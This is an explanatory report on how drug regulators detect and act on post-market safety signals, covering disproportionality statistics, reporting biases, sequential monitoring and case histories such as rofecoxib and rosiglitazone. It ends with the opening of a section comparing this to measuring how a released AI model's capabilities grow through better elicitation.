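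FDA staff read reports and run statistical screens. When they suspect that a drug is causing harm, they define the harm, collect the reports that fit the definition and judge whether the drug is a likely cause. Ball and Dal Pan, who both work at the FDA, describe this as largely expert judgement, without a fully standardised procedure. If the signal still looks important, the FDA logs it, ranks its urgency and assigns a team from its drug-review and safety offices.

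The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the FDA to publish new potential signals every quarter, as the BMJ editorial *Radical transparency in post-market oversight of medicine safety* notes. The FDA publishes them before deciding whether the drug caused the problem. The law sets no strict deadline for that decision, and the agency took three years or more to resolve most of the signals it published between 2008 and 2019, according to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*.

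Once the FDA concludes that a label should change, the same law sets short deadlines. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Discussions normally last at most another 30 days, and the FDA then has 15 days to order the change. So a US signal can be public for years before anyone decides what to do about it, while the European timetable starts the day a reviewer receives the signal.

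### Finding the reports that stand out

A regulator with 20 reports of liver failure on a drug can't work out how often the drug causes it, because the reports don't show how many cases went unreported or how many people took the drug safely. The regulator can instead use disproportionality analysis to check whether liver failure makes up a larger share of that drug's reports than of other drugs' reports.

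Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the drug under review.

| | Reports naming the harm | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug under review | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 220 | 99,780 | 100,000 |

The harm appears in 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports, or 2%. It appears in 200 of the 99,000 reports on other drugs, or about 0.2%. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio:

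(20 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 99,000) = 9.9

Another common measure starts from the number of reports one would expect if the drug and the harm had nothing to do with each other. The harm appears in 220 of all 100,000 reports, so 1,000 reports taken at random should include about 1,000 × 220 / 100,000 = 2.2 that name it. The database holds 20. The information component compares the two numbers on a scale where each whole step means a doubling:

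log2((20 + 0.5) / (2.2 + 0.5)) ≈ 2.9

A value of zero would mean that the harm appears exactly as often as expected. A value of 2.9 means that it appears about 7.6 times as often, after adding a half to each count.

The formula adds the halves because small counts vary a lot by chance. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, a statistical plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, warns that a few chance occurrences of a rare event can easily produce a false signal. If a drug is expected to have 0.05 reports of a rare disease, a single report makes the raw ratio 20. Adding a half to each number brings the ratio down to 1.5 / 0.55, or about 2.7. If there are 100 reports where 5 were expected, the raw ratio is again 20, but the adjusted ratio is still about 18. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an estimate towards "no effect", and the pull is stronger when there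 is less evidence.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual screening cut-offs:

- For the proportional reporting ratio, at least three reports, a ratio of 2 or more, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of 4 or more. Some analysts instead require the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval to be above 1, with at least three or five reports.
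- For the information component, a lower end of the 95% interval above zero.
- For a method that the FDA uses, which applies a more elaborate form of shrinkage, a lower end of the 90% interval of at least 2.

The drug in the table passes the screen easily. Its chi-square is about 138, and the 95% interval for its ratio runs from roughly 6.3 to 15.6. The lower end of the interval for its information component is about 2.2. For the single report of a rare disease, that lower end is well below zero, so the screen does not flag it.

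No cut-off is right for every database. If it is too low, false alarms take staff time away from real ones, and if it is too high, staff find real harms late or never. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends that each organisation test its cut-offs on its own database by checking how many known side effects they detect, how many alarms are false and how early the real ones appear. To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers requiring more reports to requiring a higher ratio, because a drug that raises a risk only modestly may never produce a high ratio. The agency also notes that a smaller share of alarms prove real as a drug gets older, so it may make sense to put more effort into new drugs.

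A ratio of 9.9 doesn't mean that patients on the drug are 9.9 times as likely to suffer the harm. Suppose patients send in another 4,000 reports of nausea caused by the drug. The 20 reports of the serious harm now make up 0.4% of the drug's reports, and the ratio drops to about 2, although the harm is as common as before. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies treat these ratios as risks or use them to rank drugs by safety. They see disproportionality as a first screen, to be followed by a clinical reading of the cases.

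### What publicity does to the ratio

The ratio can also rise when nothing has happened to patients. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the drug in the table, and 20 more people report the harm. They suffered it at the usual rate but would not otherwise have reported it. The drug now has 40 reports of the harm out of 1,020:

(40 / 1,020) ÷ (200 / 99,000) ≈ 19.4

The ratio has almost doubled with no new harm. It would also look more certain, because the confidence interval narrows as reports accumulate. Shrinkage doesn't help because it protects against small counts, and the counts are no longer small.

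Regulators call this stimulated reporting. A safety warning from the regulator itself can cause it, and so can lawyers advertising for clients. The effect depends on what the publicity is about. If a story doubles every kind of report about the drug, the harm still makes up 2% of them and the ratio stays at 9.9. A story about one particular harm raises the ratio. Publicity about another drug can lower it. If that publicity adds 800 reports of the same harm to the "all other drugs" row, the ratio for the drug under review falls to just below 2, and a screen with a cut-off of 2 no longer picks up the signal.

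Running more formulas doesn't correct for publicity, because publicity changes the counts that all the formulas use. *Drug-induced risk of depression*, a study of 20 years of FDA reports, accepted a signal only if four different disproportionality measures agreed. That guards against the quirks of one formula, but not against distorted counts. The study also checked its results in a separate database, which helps more, as long as the same news didn't reach the people reporting there.

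Dates can help regulators judge whether publicity caused a rise in reports. If reports began to rise before the first news story, publicity can't explain the early part of the rise. Regulators can also check when each patient fell ill, since a large number of old cases reported in the same month suggests that people are remembering and reporting past illnesses. To estimate how common the harm is, regulators also need to know how many people took the drug.

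### Checking a signal against health records

Insurance claims and medical records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so researchers can use these records to calculate rates of harm. The FDA's main system for this is Sentinel. The 2007 law required the agency to build a network covering 100 million people by 2012. The FDA began with a pilot called Mini-Sentinel and launched the full system in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. When the FDA has a question, each one runs the same program on its own data and sends back summary results, so the agency doesn't need to hold the records itself.

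A typical study compares people who have just started the drug with people who have just started another treatment for the same illness, and counts how many in each group are later diagnosed with the harm. The two groups usually differ in other ways, because doctors don't choose drugs at random. Researchers therefore match patients who were about equally likely to get either drug, judging by their age, illnesses and other medicines. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records, and insurance claims may not show whether someone smokes, takes over-the-counter aspirin, or how severe their illness is.

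A database's size also limits which harms it can detect. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 each year, a database with 50,000 users will contain about five cases after a year, some of which would have happened anyway. For very rare harms, a few detailed reports may be better evidence than a large database.

A regulator that follows a new drug through health records will want to check the results as they come in, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the drug is harmless. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Twelve monthly checks on accumulating data are not independent, because each one includes the data from all earlier months. This overlap lowers the chance to roughly 20%, which is still four times the intended 5%.

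The crudest remedy is to divide 5% by 12 and demand that each test pass at about the 0.4% level. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, but it makes the test slow to react. Sequential tests do better by setting a boundary for the whole period of monitoring in advance. One version, used for vaccines, compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected by chance, m. Whenever c is larger than m, it calculates

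c × ln(c / m) − (c − m)

and raises an alarm if the result crosses the boundary. If monitoring is to continue until chance alone would have produced 10 cases, the boundary is about 3.5. Halfway through, with five cases expected, a single ordinary test would raise an alarm at 10 cases. The sequential test waits for about 12. The regulator gets fewer false alarms and pays with a somewhat later true one.

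The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that monitors vaccines, used weekly sequential checks to detect an increase in fever-related seizures among toddlers who had received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Later work found about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses, compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection on the same day. In 2008, US vaccine advisers dropped their preference for the combined product.

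### How often signals lead to action

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of what became of the FDA's signals, covered all 603 potential signals from spontaneous reports that the agency published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action. Nearly all of the actions included a label change.

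The researchers then checked whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions on the 82 signals published in 2014 and 2015 (HealthDay, 2022). The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 of these, but at least one study corroborated the FDA's action for only 17 of the 57. Sentinel had published relevant assessments for just four signals, and none corroborated the agency's action.

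The study concluded that the FDA was either relying on evidence it hadn't made public or acting without a thorough enough evaluation. Both are possible, but the numbers don't show that the other 40 signals were false alarms. Most of the published literature consisted of case reports, and for a rare harm there may never be a better study. Adding a line to a label is also a smaller step than withdrawing a drug, so a regulator can reasonably do it on weaker evidence. It is more worrying that the FDA had spent years building a system to check signals, yet its public assessments covered only four of the resolved signals, or about one in 20.

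In Europe's figures, the apparent false-alarm rate depends heavily on which stage one counts from. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. They closed 894 without validating them, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33, or 2.7%, went to PRAC. Another 27 came from national authorities, giving the committee 60 signals in total. By the end of the year it had settled 39, 27 of which led to a label change or a wider review.

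About two-thirds of the signals that PRAC settled led to action, while about three-quarters of those at the earlier stage went no further. The FDA's 78% is closer to the PRAC figure because the agency had already screened the reports before it published a signal. A system can require little evidence for a first look and still send few weak cases to its committee, provided someone does simple checks in between.

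### Dabigatran and the familiar rival

Dabigatran is a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its main competitor was warfarin, which doctors had used for more than 50 years. In RE-LY, the trial behind the approval, investigators randomly assigned 18,113 patients to warfarin or one of two doses of dabigatran. Patients on the higher dose had about a third fewer strokes and blood clots than those on warfarin. Major bleeding was about equally common in both groups, at just over 3% a year, though dabigatran caused more bleeding in the stomach and gut and much less in the brain.

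Many reports of bleeding followed dabigatran's launch. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, counted 3,781 reports of serious harm from the drug in 2011, including 542 deaths. Warfarin, which far more people were taking, had 1,106 reports and 72 deaths. In Europe, the EMA said in November 2011 that its EudraVigilance database held 256 reports of fatal bleeding in people taking dabigatran worldwide. It advised doctors to test patients' kidney function before prescribing the drug, because dabigatran builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The FDA announced a review in December.

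The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran and warfarin between October 2010 and the end of 2011. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, there were 1.6 gut bleeds per 100,000 days of dabigatran use and 3.5 per 100,000 days of warfarin use. For bleeding in the brain, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. Dabigatran therefore had lower rates of bleeding, despite having far more reports. FDA staff, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, attributed the difference in reports to novelty and publicity. Doctors seldom report a bleed on warfarin because the risk is already familiar, but they are more likely to report one on a new drug that is in the news.

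That analysis had a serious weakness, since the researchers hadn't adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. The FDA followed it with a study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over, which matched people on dabigatran with similar people on warfarin. The study, published in 2014, found 66% less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran, 20% fewer strokes caused by clots and 14% fewer deaths, but 28% more major bleeding in the gut. The gut bleeding result reversed the earlier analysis and agreed with what RE-LY had shown before the drug went on sale.

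The alarm was therefore justified for one kind of bleeding but not for the overall comparison with warfarin. It may also have pointed to bleeds that better dosing could have prevented, which a drug can cause even if it is safer than its rival on average. In 2014, a BMJ investigation reported that the manufacturer, Boehringer Ingelheim, had not shared with regulators internal analyses suggesting that doctors could prevent many major bleeds by measuring the drug in patients' blood and adjusting the dose. The company said the analyses were not reliable enough to support that conclusion.

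Boehringer agreed in 2014 to pay $650 million to settle about 4,000 US lawsuits, without admitting fault. The harm to patients is harder to count. Someone with atrial fibrillation who stops taking a blood thinner out of fear and doesn't replace it loses protection against a stroke.

### Varenicline and seven years of a boxed warning

Varenicline, the stop-smoking drug sold in the US as Chantix, partly activates the brain receptors that nicotine acts on. The FDA approved it in 2006 and began to warn publicly about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in November 2007. In July 2009, after reviewing reports that included 98 suicides and 188 attempts, it required a boxed warning about serious psychiatric effects. It put a similar warning on bupropion, another drug for quitting smoking.

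The reports were hard to interpret because smokers have a higher suicide rate than non-smokers, and giving up nicotine can itself cause low mood, anger and anxiety. Reports also kept coming after warnings had told doctors and patients what to look for. One study of FDA reports up to 2010 found that the odds of a report describing suicidal behaviour or depression were 8.4 times as high for varenicline as for nicotine replacement. The totals also jumped in 2010 when Pfizer, the drug's maker, resubmitted hundreds of older serious reports, including about 150 suicides, that it had originally sent to the FDA in the wrong form.

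In addition to the boxed warning, the FDA required the manufacturers to run a trial, called EAGLES, to find out whether the drugs caused the harm. Investigators in 16 countries recruited 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a history of psychiatric illness. They randomly assigned the smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for another 12. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which treatment. The main outcome combined moderate and severe psychiatric events, such as agitation, depression, hostility and suicidal behaviour.

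| Share of patients with a psychiatric event | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No psychiatric history | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Psychiatric history | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

In people without a psychiatric history, varenicline had the lowest rate of the four. In people with a psychiatric history, its rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than placebo's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher. The only person in the trial who died by suicide was taking the placebo. The *Lancet* published the results in April 2016. That December, almost seven and a half years after imposing the boxed warning, the FDA removed it but kept a less prominent warning on the label.

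Some of the FDA's advisers disagreed. In September 2016, ten of the 19 members of an advisory panel voted to remove the boxed warning, four to change its wording and five to keep it. FDA reviewers had found that investigators at different sites recorded and graded psychiatric events inconsistently, which could obscure a real difference between the groups. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made bupropion, had paid for the trial. The patients with a psychiatric history also had to be stable when they joined, so the results are weaker evidence about people in the middle of a crisis.

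The warning had a downside, because varenicline works. In EAGLES, about 22% of people taking it stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 16% of those on patches and 9% on placebo. For every 1,000 smokers who used a patch because the warning had put them off varenicline, about 60 fewer would have quit for that period. Nobody knows exactly how many smokers switched for that reason. Pfizer's worldwide sales of the drug fell from $883 million in 2007 to $700 million in 2009, but publicity and earlier warnings had begun to affect sales before the boxed warning appeared.

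EAGLES was large enough to weaken the case for the boxed warning but too small to rule out very rare suicides, so the FDA had to decide without knowing whether the drug caused them. About 2,000 people took varenicline in the trial and none of them killed themselves. That result is still statistically compatible with a suicide rate of up to about one in 670 over the trial period, which would be very high for a drug that millions of people have taken.

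## How often do drug regulators find harms late?

Like the varenicline trial, the trials behind a drug's approval are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this "rule of three" in medical journals back to 1975. After a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases, the true risk could still be about 1 in 1,000. A drug with that risk would harm about 1,000 of its first million users.

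If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, each patient has a 99.9% chance of escaping harm, and the chance that all 3,000 patients in a trial escape is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a trial with no cases even less likely, so 1 in 1,000 is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The real risk may be far lower or zero. The 3 in the formula appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The calculation assumes that the investigators would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and for how long.

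Common illnesses are harder to link to a drug than rare ones, because some patients would have had them anyway. Suppose 10 in 1,000 arthritis patients have a heart attack each year, and a new painkiller raises that to 12. A one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group would expect 18 heart attacks on the drug and 15 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the trial would need more than 40,000 patients in each group. If ten million people took the drug for a year, it would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks.

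Trials also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* compared the trials of rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller sold as Vioxx, with the records of older patients in Western Australia. The trials restricted entry for people with heart disease, strokes or kidney disease. Yet in 2000, 68.8% of patients aged 65 or over who received arthritis drugs were also receiving drugs for heart and circulatory disease.

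### How many drugs turn out worse than expected

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, searched 26 annual volumes of a US compendium of drug labels for boxed warnings added after approval. Of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 56 (10.2%) gained at least one such warning or left the market for safety reasons. Forty-five gained a warning and 16 left the market, including five that did both.

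That figure understates the long-run risk, because some of the drugs had been on sale for only a year or two when the count ended. A Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this by calculating the risk at each age using only the drugs that had been on the market that long. It gave a new drug a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of launch, but it took seven years for half of all the warnings and withdrawals to appear. *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) reported that the FDA thought the analysis overstated the problem.

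Lasser and others later extended the count to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. According to The Hospitalist, 15.2% had received a boxed warning and 4.3% had left the market, and half of the boxed warnings came only after the drug had been on sale for 12 years. The study itself, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), found 26.7 warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law intended to speed up FDA reviews, compared with 21.2 per 100 approved before it. Faster reviews may have let more dangerous drugs through, but the FDA may also have become more willing to issue warnings.

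The rate is higher when researchers also count milder actions. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) counted FDA safety communications, which are public notices about a new risk, as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. It covered 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, and three drugs were withdrawn. These actions affected 71 drugs, or 32%. The median time from approval to a drug's first such action was 4.2 years.

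Two newer studies counted almost any new safety warning on the label, and both found such warnings for 69.2% of their drugs. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covered 214 drugs for rare diseases. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covered 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on indirect evidence of benefit, such as shrinking tumours. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted only withdrawals in Canada and found 22 among 528 drugs.

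| Drugs followed | What counted | Share affected | Timing |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 548 new US drugs, approved 1975–1999 | New boxed warning or withdrawal | 10.2% (estimated 20% over 25 years) | Half of changes within 7 years |
| 222 new US drugs, approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus FDA safety communications | 32% | Median 4.2 years to first event |
| 528 new drugs in Canada, approved 1990–2009 | Withdrawal only | 4.2% | Median 3.5 years to withdrawal |
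| 214 US drugs for rare diseases, approved 1999–2018 | Any safety-related label change, suspension or withdrawal | 69.2% | Mean 4.0 years to first boxed-warning change or suspension |
| 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | New label warning or precaution, boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal | 69.2% | Median 2.2 years to first action |

Most of the difference between the studies disappears when they use the same measure. Among the drugs for rare diseases, eight of 214 (3.7%) received a first boxed warning after approval. The FDA strengthened existing boxed warnings on another 23. Among the cancer drugs, two of 52 (3.8%) received a first boxed warning, and four that already had one received another. Both percentages are below the 8.2% in Lasser's study, but the drugs in that study had up to 25 years to acquire a warning, while half of the rare-disease drugs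 had less than seven.

In Downing's study, 60% of psychiatric drugs had a safety event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases, as Fricker reported for the news service ecancer. Drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at about 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, after adjustment for other differences. These drugs often reach patients after small, short trials, so more remains to be learned about them.

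All of these studies count only harms that somebody eventually found, so a regulator that stopped looking would appear to have approved safer drugs. Mooghali and colleagues found a hint of this in the cancer drugs they studied. Of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 whose follow-up studies did not. Looking harder may have uncovered more harm, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of drugs it was already worried about.

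### Harms that nobody reports

Doctors report only a small share of the harms they see. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. For specific pairings of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%, so regulators heard of roughly one case in seven.

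More recent figures from Switzerland are no better, although Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions. *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* cites a 2023 study in which health professionals reported 5% of hospital admissions caused by drug reactions, and 12% of those in which the patient died in hospital. Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, tried to raise the rate at four Swiss hospitals, which had been sending about 18 reports a year. They used the hospitals' existing diagnosis codes to find likely cases, read 814 patient charts and confirmed 200 admissions caused by drugs, from which they estimated about 500 such admissions a year. A typical chart took one minute to screen, and each confirmed case took another eight minutes to report.

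Under-reporting hides some harms much more than others. If doctors left out the same share of every harm for every drug, the disproportionality ratio would stay the same, though regulators would have fewer reports to calculate it from. A disease that almost never occurs without a drug, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels away, can also stand out in a handful of reports. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study in which Canada's reporting programme received only 4% of 674 cases, but that was still about 27 reports. When a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, however, the doctor has no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. Spontaneous reports are therefore weakest for common illnesses, where a small increase in risk can harm the most people.

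### Unseen harms and slow decisions

A regulator can act late because nobody has noticed a harm or because it delays after the harm is reported. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, measured both delays. For products launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of the harm was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was another three. Harms were reported sooner for newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to earlier withdrawals.

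The same researchers had found a similar pattern for fatal harms in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015). They identified 95 drugs that at least one country had withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed for more than two years. The delay between the first reported death and withdrawal had not shortened in 60 years. It averaged 13 years when people had died from overdoses and four years when they had died at normal doses.

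These figures may overstate how slow regulators were. A first report of harm rarely proves anything, and the studies include only drugs that some country eventually withdrew. They leave out the many drugs that received similar reports but turned out to be acceptable, where regulators were right not to act. The evidence was also often weak even when a drug was withdrawn. Case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the 462 withdrawals, although that share fell to 35% for products launched from 2000 onwards.

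Label warnings are another rough measure of whether a regulator already knew about a risk. In Canada, Lexchin found that 11 of the 22 withdrawn drugs had carried no serious warning beforehand. For the other 11, the median time was 907 days from approval to the warning and another 329 days from the warning to withdrawal. Some harms took far longer to emerge. Health Canada took more than 21 years to act on the cancer risk of calcitonin, a hormone drug.

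Boxed warnings often follow a weaker warning about the same harm. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021) examined 83 antibody drugs in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* and found 19 boxed warnings that the FDA had added after approval. In 14 cases, the label had already carried a weaker warning about that harm, at a median of 3.6 years earlier. The date of a boxed warning therefore often shows when the regulator took a risk more seriously, and the regulator may have first suspected the harm years before.

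### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved Merck's rofecoxib in May 1999. It was one of the COX-2 inhibitors, a new class of painkillers designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. To test this, Merck ran the VIGOR trial, which gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts, rofecoxib relieved the arthritis about as well as naproxen and caused roughly half as much serious stomach and gut damage. But the results Merck submitted to the FDA in June 2000 also showed that 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

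VIGOR recorded 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and four on naproxen, but it had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. The investigators favoured the second explanation, since naproxen can stop blood platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does. Naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference. With so few cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 15, and at the bottom of that range naproxen would need to prevent only about 40%. Aspirin had prevented 44% of first heart attacks in a large trial of American doctors in the 1980s. The naproxen explanation was therefore possible, but it required naproxen to be strongly protective and chance to have inflated the difference.

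The FDA had seen the signal by then, but it responded slowly and mildly. It prepared two reports on rofecoxib's heart risks in February 2001. Scientists urged it to demand further safety trials, but it asked only for precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. The agency couldn't order a label change until the 2007 law gave it that power, and it negotiated with Merck over the wording until April 2002. Canada issued its own warning that month. Despite the warning, rofecoxib was still the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, as Lexchin notes.

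Merck's APPROVe trial was meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, but it also showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people. By September 2004, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had suffered such an event. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the increase became clear after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide that September.

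Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in the *Lancet* in late 2004 that pooling earlier trials could have revealed rofecoxib's heart risk sooner. They combined trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions, and found that by the end of 2000 the drug had already been associated with 2.3 times as many heart attacks as the comparison treatments (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). Merck replied that the analysis left out relevant trials and mixed comparisons with naproxen and comparisons with placebo. A pooled analysis that Merck had funded and published in 2001 found no excess of events over placebo, but its interval ran from 49% fewer events to 38% more, so it could not rule out a substantial risk.

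In 2009, Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials. They used data uncovered by lawsuits against Merck, and several of them had consulted for the patients who were suing. By June 2001, patients on rofecoxib had 35% more deaths and clot-related events than patients on placebo, though the confidence interval just reached no effect. By April 2002, when the new label appeared, the increase was 39%, with an interval from 7% to 80%. The 2001 evidence may not have justified withdrawing the drug, but together with VIGOR it was enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart attacks, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

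The number of people harmed by the delay is uncertain. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks or strokes worldwide, based on 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe and more than 80 million users. That is probably too high, because many people took rofecoxib for a few weeks, while patients in APPROVe took it for up to three years. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

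### Rosiglitazone

The FDA also approved rosiglitazone in May 1999, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia for type 2 diabetes. The FDA approved it because it lowered blood sugar, without a long trial to show whether it reduced heart attacks. Doctors soon learned that it could cause heart failure. In a statement published with Lasser's study in 2002, her co-author Sidney Wolfe, of the campaign group Public Citizen, complained that new bold-type warnings of heart failure on Avandia and its rival Actos should have been boxed warnings. The FDA boxed the warnings on both drugs in August 2007.

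Heart attacks were a separate question, and for several years the evidence was spread across dozens of small trials that nobody had combined. GlaxoSmithKline pooled 42 of them and found that patients taking the drug had about 31% more cases of reduced blood flow to the heart, a category that includes heart attacks and angina. It gave this result to the FDA in August 2006. The agency began its own analysis but did not warn the public until May 2007, nine months later.

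In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published their own meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several trials, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They could do this because GlaxoSmithKline had put its trial results online after settling a lawsuit about another drug. Across 42 trials, they found 43% higher odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%.

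The result was fragile because it rested on few heart attacks, 86 among about 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among about 12,300 others. A handful of cases could have moved the interval across zero. Nissen and Wolski compared patients within each trial before combining the results, which is the right method. Simply adding up the patients across trials gives heart attack rates of 0.55% and 0.59%, which makes rosiglitazone look slightly safer. Those totals are misleading because some trials put many more patients on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatment, and those trials could have low heart attack rates for unrelated reasons, such as being short.

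GlaxoSmithKline replied that long trials were more reliable than a collection of short ones. It published early results from its own long trial, RECORD, but they were inconclusive. In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of heart problems from reduced blood flow, but 22 to 1 to keep it on the market. The FDA added a boxed warning about that risk in November.

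RECORD's final results, from 4,447 patients followed for more than five years, appeared in 2009. The estimated risk of heart attack was 14% higher on rosiglitazone, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 63% higher. This range includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had found. The patients and their doctors also knew which drug each patient was taking, and an FDA reviewer found cases that he thought the investigators had mishandled. When the advisers met again in July 2010, 12 of the 33 voted to withdraw the drug, and most of the others wanted tighter restrictions or stronger warnings.

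On September 23, 2010, American and European regulators announced different decisions on largely the same evidence. The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending rosiglitazone. The FDA kept it available, but new patients could have it only if other drugs, including Actos, did not suit them. The FDA also stopped the trial that had the best chance of settling the question, a direct comparison of rosiglitazone with Actos, because it no longer thought it acceptable to enrol patients.

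The FDA instead asked for an independent re-examination of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reviewed the trial's records and reached much the same results as the original investigators. The FDA decided in November 2013 to lift the main restrictions and ended the remaining special requirements in December 2015. By then few American doctors prescribed the drug, and it never returned to the European market.

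RECORD had not shown that rosiglitazone was harmless to the heart, and its interval was still as wide as before. In 2020, Joshua Wallach and colleagues published a larger analysis in the *BMJ*, using individual patients' records from 33 trials. They found 17% higher odds of a heart attack, with an interval from 8% lower to 51% higher, and a clearer increase in heart failure. More than 20 years after the drug's approval, researchers still did not know whether it raised the risk of a heart attack, or by how much.

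GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to give the FDA some of its safety data on Avandia, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs. The missing data included studies that European regulators had asked for because they were worried about Avandia's effects on the heart.

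## How much more can a released model do once people learn to use it better?

After an AI model is released, people learn to get more out of it through better elicitation and scaffolding. This makes its risks harder to assess than those of the drug rosiglitazone. Any effect rosiglitazone had on the heart stayed the same for 20 years while the evidence about it changed. Experiments that start from one model and vary how people use it have found gains ranging from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

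### Measuring a gain in training compute

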